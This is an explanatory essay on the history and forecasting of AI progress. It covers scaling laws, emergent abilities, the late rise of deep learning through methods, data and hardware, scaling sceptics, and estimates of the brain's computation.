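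Kaplan and colleagues knew that their simple curve had to bend, because two of their formulas contradicted each other beyond about 9 × 10²³ FLOP. Past that point, one formula predicted a loss below the minimum given by the other for the amount of text their recipe would use. They described this point as many orders of magnitude away and uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. A few months later, the computation used to train GPT-3 came within a factor of three of it.

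### Dividing computation between size and data

Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most of any extra computation on a larger model. With ten times the computation, the model should grow 5.5 times larger and the training text only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which sets how quickly the corrections to the parameters shrink during training. Kaplan and colleagues had used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was. Many of their models were also very small.

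Hoffmann and colleagues tested their recipe by training Chinchilla with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects, it scored 67.5%, more than 7 points higher.

They also fitted a formula with separate terms for size and data, but Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that it did not match the data. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the resulting formula called for about 70 tokens per parameter although Chinchilla had used 20. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from the colours of a published graph and obtained:

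L = 1.82 + 482 / N^0.348 + 2,085 / D^0.366

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Putting the two models into this formula shows what was wrong with Gopher:

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

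Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. By the same formula, a model with a good balance between size and training text would have matched Gopher with roughly half the computation, so improving that balance would have helped about as much as doubling the hardware.

*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with scale because the exponents for tokens and parameters are nearly equal. Many developers have since trained models on well over 20 tokens per parameter because, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a small model trained for longer than the ideal time costs less to run afterwards.

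If model size and data grow together, their exponents combine into a single exponent of about 0.18 for computation. Ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by about a third. At Chinchilla's scale, that is less than 3% of the whole loss, because most of the remaining loss is the floor. At 10²⁰ FLOP, within the range that Kaplan and colleagues measured, the cut is about 10% of the whole loss, close to their 11%. The two formulas agree where both were fitted to data but diverge at larger scales, so a curve that fits well over many orders of magnitude can still be wrong beyond them.

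### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

These laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now follow it with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for correct answers. A score can't exceed 100%, so researchers often fit an S-shaped curve, as in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025):

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

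R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B is the steepness of the curve. If B is 1, using ten times C_mid achieves 91% of the possible gain, so more computation can add little.

Researchers have not settled on the S-curve. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), a team trained 63 models on more than 50,000 mathematics problems and fitted a power law instead. Most runs end long before the S-curve flattens, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) warns that the ceiling can't be identified reliably without very long runs. The same paper found that a model's pretraining loss predicts its score after reinforcement learning more closely than its score before. More pretraining therefore still helps when reinforcement learning follows.

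*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Both fitted the data almost perfectly, but their forecasts were highly reliable only up to about twice the computation. The forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning than for mathematics.

A model can also use more computation when it answers, by writing out longer reasoning or by making many attempts. In November 2024 Time reported that OpenAI's o1-preview beat the company's GPT-4o on several tests because it spent more time reasoning, although the two were reportedly similar in scale. If a model solves a problem with probability p and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5%, a hundred attempts give a more than 99% chance of success, but with p at 0.1% the chance is less than 10%. Repetition therefore helps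 most with problems that the model already solves occasionally, and only if someone can recognise the right answer.

*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) combined the two kinds of computation by fitting a separate pretraining curve for each number of attempts. With either one attempt or a hundred, the forecasts were useful only when the largest model used to fit the curve was trained with at least about a hundredth of the target model's training compute.

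### From lower error to new abilities

*The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay the pseudonymous writer Gwern wrote after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, explains why a lower loss should bring new abilities. A model that predicts text first learns which letters are common, then how to spell words, and then which words occur together. These steps reduce the loss quickly. The remaining loss is hard to reduce without some grasp of the subject. For example, always matching "he" and "she" to the right person, rather than guessing, lowers the average loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. The later reductions are therefore tiny, but they depend on grammar, facts and reasoning.

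In the strong form of the hypothesis, researchers need only a network design that scales well. Larger networks trained on varied data will then develop more sophisticated behaviour because such behaviour helps them predict. GPT-3 could learn a new task from a few examples in its input, although nobody had designed it to. Gwern attributes a weaker form to DeepMind at that time, in which researchers still have to find the right algorithms one by one and use computation mainly to find them. Gwern had leaned towards the strong form in *2019 News*, before GPT-3 existed, so he did not invent it to explain that model's success.

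OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of its computation, according to the company's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to forecast how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecasts were good except for the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than expected. On a different task, earlier models had scored lower as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI concluded that some capabilities "remain hard to predict".

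### How a smooth curve can look like a threshold

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and fails if any step is wrong. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the task is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power.

| Accuracy per step | Chance of getting all 20 right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

As a model's accuracy on each step of a multi-step task rises gradually from 80% to 99%, its success on the whole task can go from almost none to near-mastery. Someone who tests only the finished task could easily conclude that the model had crossed a threshold.

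The table does not show how much computation the climb takes. Raising accuracy per step from 90% to 99% means cutting the error tenfold. If that error fell as slowly as Chinchilla's reducible loss, the climb would take about 400,000 times as much computation, or eight years at the pace of growth since 2020. A task with more steps would start its climb later but need the same multiple of computation to complete it. A smooth law therefore explains why an ability goes undetected for a long time. It explains a sudden jump only if accuracy per step improves much faster than loss, or if the models tested differ greatly in scale.

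The steps of real tasks are not independent either. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites a measurement in which only 9% of the tokens in ordinary text were "key", and a model's success on tasks depended almost entirely on how well it predicted those tokens. A long answer may contain only a few places where a mistake would make it fail, so it may be more likely to be correct than its length suggests.

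Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether such jumps are real. That year, Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models (*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, 2022). They listed 137 examples, according to *Emergence* (2025), a review covering several sciences. The review also quotes the best-known reply, in which Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that all-or-nothing scoring produces the apparent jumps and that measures giving partial credit show smooth, predictable progress.

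Partial credit works well for tasks like the one with 20 steps, but it can also mislead. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) examined a word-unscrambling task, scoring each answer by the number of edits needed to make it correct. This score improved steadily at first and then stopped improving, and it had little to do with whether the model found the word.

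Some jumps also remain when performance is measured differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked performance on two sets of multiple-choice exams during training, using accuracy, the probability the model gave to the right answer, and a score based on the probabilities it gave to all the answers. All three began to improve only after the pretraining loss had dropped below a certain level. This is the best evidence against the claim that jumps come only from scoring. But a better method can reach the same loss with less computation, so the threshold does not correspond to a fixed amount of hardware.

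Multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because the forecast has to cover the wrong answers as well as the right one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) points out that a model may give the right answer more probability than before and still choose a wrong one whose probability has risen even more.

Real jumps in ability can coexist with smooth scaling laws. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises a 2023 proposal by Michaud and colleagues that a network learns many separate skills, starting with those it needs most often. Each skill may arrive suddenly, but the loss averaged over thousands of them falls smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) offers some support. During training, several statistics of the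 models' output changed abruptly at the same time, while the loss curve showed no abrupt change. Those changes occurred within single training runs, so they provide little evidence about what happens as model size increases.

If Michaud and colleagues are right, researchers can forecast the average loss without knowing which ability will come next. Kaplan and colleagues had already compared the loss to economic growth, from which nobody can tell what technologies will drive it.

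### Why the rise came late

If error falls so regularly, neural networks should have improved gradually from the 1980s onwards, and researchers should have noticed. Gwern, in *Why Was Deep Learning a Surprise*, argues that this didn't happen because finding out what works was too expensive. He grants that, with the right techniques, existing supercomputers could have produced impressive demonstrations years earlier, which would have justified more investment. But researchers could find those techniques only through many failed runs, and nobody would pay for those runs on a supercomputer. The search became possible once computing was so cheap that the runs needed almost no funding.

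Competition between methods made the delay longer. Like Sutton, Gwern notes that building knowledge into programs helps while computers are weak. He adds that the most general methods look worst at this stage because they have the most to learn from the data. Since they perform worse than their rivals, few researchers work on them, and they continue to look useless. Hardware improves until a single graphics card is enough for them to beat the rivals, and the field appears to change suddenly. This hardware overhang differs from Moravec's because nobody yet knew how to use the powerful machines for neural networks.

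Gwern calls this a trap and considers it unavoidable. He writes that there is "no alternate history" in which neural networks win in the 1970s. He thinks convolution in the 1970s would have sped things up only a little, and that backpropagation in the 1950s would have made little difference because there was so little to apply it to.

The Cray-1, a supercomputer that appeared in 1976, had a peak speed of about 160 million FLOP/s. At that speed it would have needed roughly 93 years to train AlexNet, but only about 18 minutes to train LeCun's slimmer digit reader. Even at a tenth of its peak speed, it could have trained several digit readers a day, which would have allowed for many failed attempts. A group with access to the machine, the two key methods and ten thousand scanned digits could have achieved the 1989 result more than ten years earlier. So Gwern underrates what discovering the methods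 earlier might have achieved.

But the digit reader did not win over the field when it appeared, even though banks adopted its successors. An earlier one would probably have been received the same way, since the computing power needed for larger images was even further away.

Evidence from language models supports Gwern more strongly. Kaplan and colleagues' measurements go down to about 10¹⁵ FLOP, which would have taken the Cray-1 ten weeks at full speed. Their formula gives a loss there of about 4.7 per token, or roughly 1.6 bits per character. *The Scaling Hypothesis* quotes a 1996 result in which a program that counted sequences of letters reached 1.46 bits. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different texts, but it favors the network, since it assumes a design from 2017 and leaves out the arithmetic for the vocabulary. Even with forty years of later methods, a language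 model on the best hardware of the 1970s would have done no better than a program that counted letter sequences.

Gwern's trap is less convincing as a general rule. If Sutton is right about the speech competition, a method that learned from data and needed a lot of computation beat hand-built systems in the 1970s. It had a sponsor and a problem of the right size. Neural networks might also have advanced sooner if somebody had funded the failed attempts. The online essay *nature of progress in deep learning* says it is hard to name any single thing that could have brought AlexNet forward by ten years. Its best suggestion is to support large organisations that gradually improve shared software and hardware. These numbers make a neural-network victory in the 1970s look impossible, but they don't rule out one a few years before 2012.

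### What the laws leave out

A scaling law describes a method that already exists. Kaplan and colleagues could draw their curves because they had the Transformer, reliable ways to train it, and billions of words of training text. Nobody had such a curve in the 1990s. Gwern, who normally trusts trend graphs, couldn't remember one that should have convinced him then.

A scaling law also doesn't determine what other methods could achieve. Hoffmann and colleagues found a different balance between model size and data largely by changing how they ran the training. The machine learning blog post *Headroom for AI development* estimates that a baby learns a good model of language from 0.01% of the tokens that a large language model typically needs. A child also sees, hears and acts, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that far more efficient learning is possible. Theory gives little guidance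 on the limits. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it remains unclear why the loss follows a power law.

Forecasting a model's error is also not enough to forecast its ability, as Gwern's change of mind illustrates. In 2020 he put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character and argued that a model that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand it. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), he wrote that even small models like GPT-2 seem to predict the next token better than people do, though they remain far worse at practical tasks. Matching people's average error was the wrong test of ability, perhaps because people do better on the few tokens that matter.

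The loss can also understate progress. Henighan and colleagues trained models to generate images and then retrained them to classify images. Larger models kept classifying better, even at sizes where the loss for generating images had almost reached its minimum.

The gap between error and ability helps to explain a dispute that began in November 2024. Time reported that OpenAI's unreleased model Orion had disappointed the company in internal tests, and that Sutskever, AlexNet's co-author, now thought the gains from larger models had levelled off. Anthropic said it had seen no deviation from the scaling laws. Both accounts could be true, because a model's loss can fall exactly as predicted while its users notice little improvement. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the scaling view, concluded that AI had hit a wall. Models have improved greatly since then, but much of the improvement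 came from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, which the 2020 scaling laws did not cover.

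## The view that methods, data and tools were the limit

Scaling laws predict how a network improves as it grows, provided it learns at all. Before about 2010, adding layers often stopped a network from learning, and faster ordinary computers did little to help. People who doubt that computing power was the only limit say that AI also lacked ways to train deep networks, large collections of labelled examples, and chips and software suited to the arithmetic of neural networks.

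### Why deep networks did not learn

As backpropagation works its way back through a network, it multiplies the correction at each layer by a weight and by the slope of the neuron's curve. The traditional curve, the sigmoid, squeezes any input into a value between 0 and 1, and its slope is never more than 1/4. In the simplest case, a chain with one neuron per layer and every weight equal to 1, each layer leaves at most a quarter of the correction:

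| Layers the correction passes through | Largest share that remains |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1/64 |
| 5 | 1/1,024 |
| 10 | about one millionth |
| 20 | about one million-millionth |

After passing back through ten layers, the correction is so small that the first layer's weights barely move from their random starting values, and every later layer receives scrambled input. Researchers call this the vanishing gradient problem. The gradient is the set of slopes used to work out which way to move each parameter. Larger weights can cause the opposite problem. If each layer multiplies the correction by 1.5, twenty layers multiply it by more than 3,000, and the parameters swing wildly. Sepp Hochreiter, then a student in Munich, analysed both effects in his 1991 diploma thesis.

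The best argument that methods were the limit is that faster computers are a poor fix for slow learning in a network's early layers. If the first layer learns a million times too slowly, training needs something like a million times as many steps, and chips that double in speed every two years take forty years to provide them. Changing the activation function, the curve that converts a unit's input to its output, can solve the problem without more computing power.

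In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues got around the problem by training the layers one at a time before training the whole network. Simpler fixes followed in 2010. Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio showed that the usual way of choosing random starting weights made signals fade from layer to layer. They derived a better rule, which gives the weights a variance of 1/n in a layer with n inputs and n outputs. Vinod Nair and Hinton promoted the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Its slope is 1 whenever the neuron is active, so it does not shrink the correction. ReLU was the simpler activation function that sped up AlexNet's training.

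In 2015, Sergey Ioffe and Christian Szegedy of Google introduced batch normalisation, which rescales the input to each neuron's curve during training to a standard average and spread. This keeps neurons away from the flat ends of the curve. Ioffe and Szegedy tested it on a deep network that used the old sigmoid curve to sort pictures into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. The network got 69.8% of the pictures right with normalisation, but never did better than random guessing without it.

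Later that year Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft introduced residual connections, which add the input of a group of layers to the group's output. When the correction passes back through the group during training, it is then multiplied by 1 plus a small number instead of by a small number alone. The team had found that an ordinary network with 56 layers made more mistakes than one with 20, even on the pictures it had trained on, so a shortage of data was not the cause. They doubted that vanishing gradients were the cause either, since both networks used normalisation. Whatever the cause, residual connections let them train a network with 152 layers, and they won that year's ImageNet contest.

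The dates don't fit the claim that these repairs ended the long delay. Normalisation and residual connections arrived three years after AlexNet, which had only eight layers. Their benefits also depend on depth. In He and colleagues' comparison on ImageNet, networks with 18 layers had an error of about 27.9% with or without residual connections. At 34 layers, the connections cut the error from 28.5% to 25.0%. The same group devised a new rule for setting the starting weights in ReLU networks. A 22-layer network learned with either this rule or Glorot and Bengio's, but a 30-layer network learned only with the new one. Someone in 1995 had enough computing power to train a narrow network with thirty layers, but had little reason to build one when five layers read digits well and large photographs were still impractical.

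Other repairs existed long before they succeeded. Kunihiko Fukushima used the ReLU curve in 1969. LeCun's 1989 digit reader already had starting weights that shrank as the number of inputs grew, and a steeper curve centred on zero. In 1998 LeCun and three co-authors published the 1/n rule that Glorot and Bengio arrived at twelve years later for layers of equal size. In 1997 Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a network for sequences that preserved the correction by adding instead of multiplying, much as residual connections do. These ideas may have been neglected because few people could run networks large enough to need them, or because the field was small and discouraged and its members overlooked each other's work.

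Schmidhuber's group provided the best evidence that computing power could make some of the repairs unnecessary. In 2010 Dan Cireșan and colleagues trained plain networks with up to nine hidden layers, using ordinary backpropagation and an S-shaped curve like LeCun's, without first training the layers one at a time. They used a graphics card that did the main calculations about 40 times as fast as an ordinary processor, and they continually made new distorted copies of the training images. Their best network misread only 0.35% of the digits in a standard test, a record at the time. Networks of that depth therefore needed some care and a lot of computation, but no new theory. The models of the 2020s are far deeper and could hardly have worked without the later repairs.

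### Pictures for the network to learn from

As a doctoral student, Fei-Fei Li built Caltech 101, a set of 9,000 images in 101 categories, and learned from it the value of a large collection. At Princeton in 2007, she set out to collect images of almost every kind of object people know by sight, using 22,000 categories from WordNet, a database of English words. Her group calculated that students would need more than 18 years to choose and label the pictures. Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, cut this to two years. Three people looked at each of the 14 million images, according to Understanding AI.

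The result, ImageNet, drew little interest. A mentor had told Li that she had taken the idea "way too far", and the conference that accepted her paper in 2009 gave it a poster instead of a talk. To attract attention, she turned part of the collection into a contest with 1,000 categories. The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, a mathematically elegant method that many researchers then preferred to neural networks. The 2010 winner was only slightly better than existing work, and the 2011 winner barely improved on the 2010 result. Li began to wonder whether her critics had been right.

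AlexNet needed so many pictures because it had about 60 million parameters to set. Picking one category out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the labels on its 1.2 million training images from ImageNet hold about 12 million bits, or roughly one for every five parameters. The labels of Caltech 101 hold about 60,000 bits, or roughly one for every thousand parameters. A network of AlexNet's size could easily have memorised those labels without learning much about pictures in general. Even ImageNet was barely enough. AlexNet's developers multiplied it by 2,048 with shifted and mirrored copies of the images, and wrote that they would otherwise have had to use much smaller networks.

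In a 2016 essay for the website Edge, the scientist and entrepreneur Alexander Wissner-Gross suggested that datasets might be what limits progress in AI. He listed six well-known advances, including Deep Blue and Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* On average, they came about 18 years after someone had proposed the main algorithm but less than three years after a suitable dataset became available.

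Six cases chosen in hindsight are too few to establish this, and whichever ingredient arrives last will tend to look like the cause. Wissner-Gross paired Deep Blue with a collection of grandmaster games from 1991, although Deep Blue owed its strength largely to newer chips. ImageNet is better evidence that data mattered, but researchers had already used the same pictures with support vector machines for two years and gained little.

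Cheap computing also made the pictures usable. Understanding AI estimates that graphics cards were "hundreds" of times as fast as an ordinary processor. If they were 200 times as fast, AlexNet's five or six days of training would have taken about three years without them. Li also depended on cheap computing to build the collection, since she found candidate images with Google's image search and hired workers through Mechanical Turk, a website that was only a couple of years old when she began. A university laboratory could hardly have afforded to build ImageNet much before 2007, which is also about when graphics chips became easy to program. Someone else might have taken several more years to build such a collection, but even with the pictures, researchers in the 1990s would have had too little computing power to use them.

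Data may be limiting progress again. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on data from outside and tens of billions on computing. Some people guess that about a fifth of that computing goes into producing data. Producing data works well in mathematics and programming, where a computer can generate problems, check the answers and keep the correct ones for training. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play chess at a superhuman level in four hours by playing against itself. But much of what people know about running a chip factory, for example, exists only in their heads. Tom Reed, formerly of the research organisation GovAI, expects collecting such knowledge to take months or years, however much computing a company has.

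### Chips that suited the arithmetic

Operations per second don't measure how well a machine suits a particular program. Sara Hooker, then a computer scientist at Google, argued in *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) that a research idea often succeeds because it fits the available hardware and software, and that better ideas can fail for lack of a suitable machine. Her main example is the lost decades of neural networks.

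An ordinary processor works through its instructions more or less one at a time and fetches data from memory through a single channel. This design works well for word-processing software, but a layer of a neural network requires thousands or millions of independent multiplications, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for numbers to arrive. A graphics chip has hundreds of simple units that multiply at once, because drawing a video game scene also requires many small, separate calculations.

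Several groups built special chips for neural networks in the late 1980s and 1990s. Hooker explains that these groups had no consumer sales to fund the next version, and that a new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. Ordinary chips kept improving in the meantime, so a design that was ten times as fast as they were at the start of a three-year project would have been only about three and a half times as fast by the time it was ready. Graphics chips avoided this problem because sales to video game players funded their development.

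Hooker finds the same pattern in software. Until the mid-1990s, AI researchers mostly wrote in LISP and Prolog, programming languages suited to logical rules but awkward for neural networks. Shared software for neural networks became common only in the 2000s.

Before CUDA, researchers who used graphics chips had to disguise their calculations as graphics. CUDA solved this problem by letting programmers write a short program, called a kernel, that all the units on a chip run at the same time on different data. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had in mind uses such as weather simulation and oil exploration. Investors disliked the expense, and the company's share price fell by about 70% by the end of 2008. In 2009, Hinton's group used CUDA to train a network that recognised speech. Hinton then told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and asked the company for a free one, but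 it refused. Downloads of CUDA declined for three years after 2009. If Nvidia had given up on CUDA, researchers might have had to go on disguising their calculations as graphics.

Hooker illustrates the advantage of graphics chips with two experiments. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two ordinary cores and four graphics chips. The comparison supports her point that graphics chips are more efficient, but it also shows that enough ordinary processors could do the job. Her claim that ordinary processors made it impossible to train networks with several layers goes too far, since LeCun trained his digit reader on a workstation.

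The hardware lottery therefore mostly changes how to count computing power. A machine badly suited to networks gives them less usable computation for the money, which is still a shortage of computing power. Moravec met this problem with the Connection Machine. Hooker also argues, more radically, that unsuitable hardware may have held back ideas better than today's. She concedes that this is hard to test, because nobody can rerun history with different chips. Her best recent example is the capsule network, a 2017 design meant to handle rotated objects better than convolution. It runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that now dominate AI.

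*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to language models, arguing that chips built for the Transformer could keep researchers from finding out whether text diffusion, which refines a whole passage in repeated steps, would be better in the long run. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out that researchers can also influence the hardware by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before those chips are widely available, which creates a market for them.

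### The sceptics of scaling

Some of the people who helped build large networks now think that methods are the limit, though several of them accept that hardware was the limit earlier. In an interview with The Indian Express, *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), Hooker, who is one of them, said that deep networks had failed for three decades until graphics chips made them work. But she also said that making Transformers bigger no longer yields gains and that scaling laws are "broken now". She expects more from methods that let a model learn after its initial training or spend longer on hard questions, and she has co-founded a company, Adaption Labs, to develop them.

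Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* supports this with small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, for example, outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of its parameters. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she also found a systematic trend in two years of entries to a public ranking of open models. But parameter count is a poor measure of computation. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Llama used roughly a fifth of Falcon's training compute. It used more compute than BLOOM 176B, another large model in her comparison. Better methods and data must explain why Llama beat Falcon, but the saving in compute is closer to fivefold than twentyfold.

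Hooker also predicted in February 2026 that no leading laboratory would quadruple the size of its model within the next year, as she told Observer in *Sara Hooker Raises $50M to Challenge A.I.'s Conventional Wisdom* (2026). The leading companies don't publish the sizes of their models, so outsiders may never know whether she was right. She may well be, since GPT-5 had already broken the old pattern of growth, and a company can put extra computation into longer training instead. Her broader claim looks weaker. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how its pretraining had improved over time, as Zvi noted in *AI #196*. The figures were for perplexity, which is another way of stating the loss. They don't show how much of the improvement came from computation, but they do show that pretraining had not stopped producing gains.

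At an event in Seoul in October 2026, LeCun said that language models do well in programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but that most information about the real world is much harder to predict. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported his example in *AI 教父”杨立昆：下一代 AI 须理解现实世界*: a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He predicts that the next breakthrough will come from "world models", systems that learn how the physical world behaves and can predict the results of their actions.

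LeCun's own design predicts a compressed description of what will happen next instead of every pixel or word. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* describes a robot that used a version of this design to move objects it had never seen before. The article also finds little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon. It supports LeCun's complaint about inefficient learning with the example of Waymo's driverless cars, which have covered more than 200 million miles, or hundreds of human lifetimes of driving. LeCun expects language models to be good at mathematics, so mathematical results don't count against him, even the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge found in November 2026. Driving and household robots are the right tests of his view, and neither has settled the question yet.

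The Decoder (2025) reported François Chollet's view that anyone who really understood intelligence could train an artificial general intelligence (AGI) for a million dollars. At about $2 an hour for a chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a million dollars buys roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP, a little over twice GPT-3's training compute. Toby Pohlen, who had left DeepMind to help found the AI company xAI, replied that DeepMind also used to think massive scale was unnecessary, until the evidence repeatedly suggested otherwise.

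Chollet devised ARC-AGI, a series of tests using unfamiliar puzzles, to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The third version puts the system into simple games without telling it the rules or the goal. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on it and needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model worked out compact logical descriptions of how each game behaved. This is strong evidence that scaled-up language models can learn efficiently in a new setting, at least when the setting is a simple game. The result is also relevant to LeCun's doubts, since GPT-6 Astra built something like a small world model without using his design.

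Other ARC results favour Chollet. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with a setup that preserved its reasoning between moves, but 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes. OpenAI had already tripled an earlier model's score by changing two settings, without any more training (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). On the second version of the test, the best score in the annual competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in December 2026. The winning system ran offline but used open-source AI, according to the team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026), so it probably benefited from expensive training that others had paid for. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, reached 36% on the public ranking. That is impressive for its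 size, but far from the million-dollar AGI that Chollet described.

In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, though a year earlier he had called the 2010s the age of scaling (quoted in *Is AI progress slowing down?*). He expected a return to research because the supply of text is finite and models generalise much worse than people. He told Patel that a hundred times more scale would make a difference but would not transform everything. At the recent growth rate of fivefold a year, training compute will not have grown that much until late 2028. Sutskever later clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025), a forecast too vague for the results of 2026 to refute.

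Sutskever was more definite that computing power was the bottleneck in the 1990s, when, he said, people had good ideas but could only give demonstrations too small to convince anyone. He thinks it no longer limits new ideas in the same way. AlexNet needed two graphics chips, and no experiment in the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer used more than 64, which he reckoned were worth about two of today's. Patel objected that the Transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more computation, and Sutskever agreed. His company, Safe Superintelligence, has raised $3 billion to look for new methods. He considers that enough to prove an idea, although public estimates put OpenAI's spending on experiments at $5 billion to $6 billion a year.

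## How much computing a brain does, and how forecasts use the figure

Judging whether computing power still limits AI requires some idea of how much would be enough. In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on the risks of AI, produced two reports that used the human brain as the benchmark. Joseph Carlsmith estimated how much computing a brain does, and his colleague Ajeya Cotra used the figure to forecast when AI would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

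Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to do any mental task that a brain can do, given the right software. He did not look for the smallest possible number. He compared himself to someone who wants to build a brick bridge and can study only one existing bridge. If it contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better design might need far fewer. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods, one of them on two different parts of the brain:

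| Method | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|
| Counting signals at synapses and modelling neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Scaling up from the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ |
| Scaling up from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Physical limits on energy use | At most about 10²¹ |
| Communication capacity | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

### Counting synapses and spikes

When a neuron fires, it sends a brief electrical pulse, or spike, to its synapses. At each synapse the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the next neuron, which fires in turn if its voltage gets high enough. Carlsmith estimated how often spikes arrive at synapses and how much arithmetic it would take to reproduce the effect of each one:

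10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses × 0.1 to 1 spike per second = 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arriving per second

10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike = 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

A single FLOP is enough to add the synapse's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. The allowance of 100 covers details such as how a spike's effect builds up and fades, and the changes in synapses that make learning possible. Several older estimates assumed that neurons fire about 100 times a second. Carlsmith thought this far too high because spikes use a lot of energy. By one calculation, neurons in the cortex averaging just 1.8 spikes a second would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes.

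A program would also have to work out when each of the 100 billion neurons fires. A simple curve like those in artificial networks, calculated 100 times a second, takes 100 FLOP/s per neuron. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the currents through a neuron's membrane, take about a million FLOP/s per neuron. For the whole brain, the total is again between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The agreement between the two ranges is weaker evidence than it looks, since Carlsmith admitted that he had started from one FLOP per spike and added a margin rather than working the ranges out independently.

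The count could be much too low. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike had arrived, it would need at least 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The main argument for still higher figures is that dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs, can produce spikes of their own, so they may do a good deal of processing before any signal reaches the cell body. Carlsmith cites a 2015 estimate by the machine learning researcher Tim Dettmers that includes this processing and comes to 10²¹ FLOP/s. Dettmers likened a single neuron to a small convolutional network and considered his figure a lower bound because it left out most of the chemistry inside the cell.

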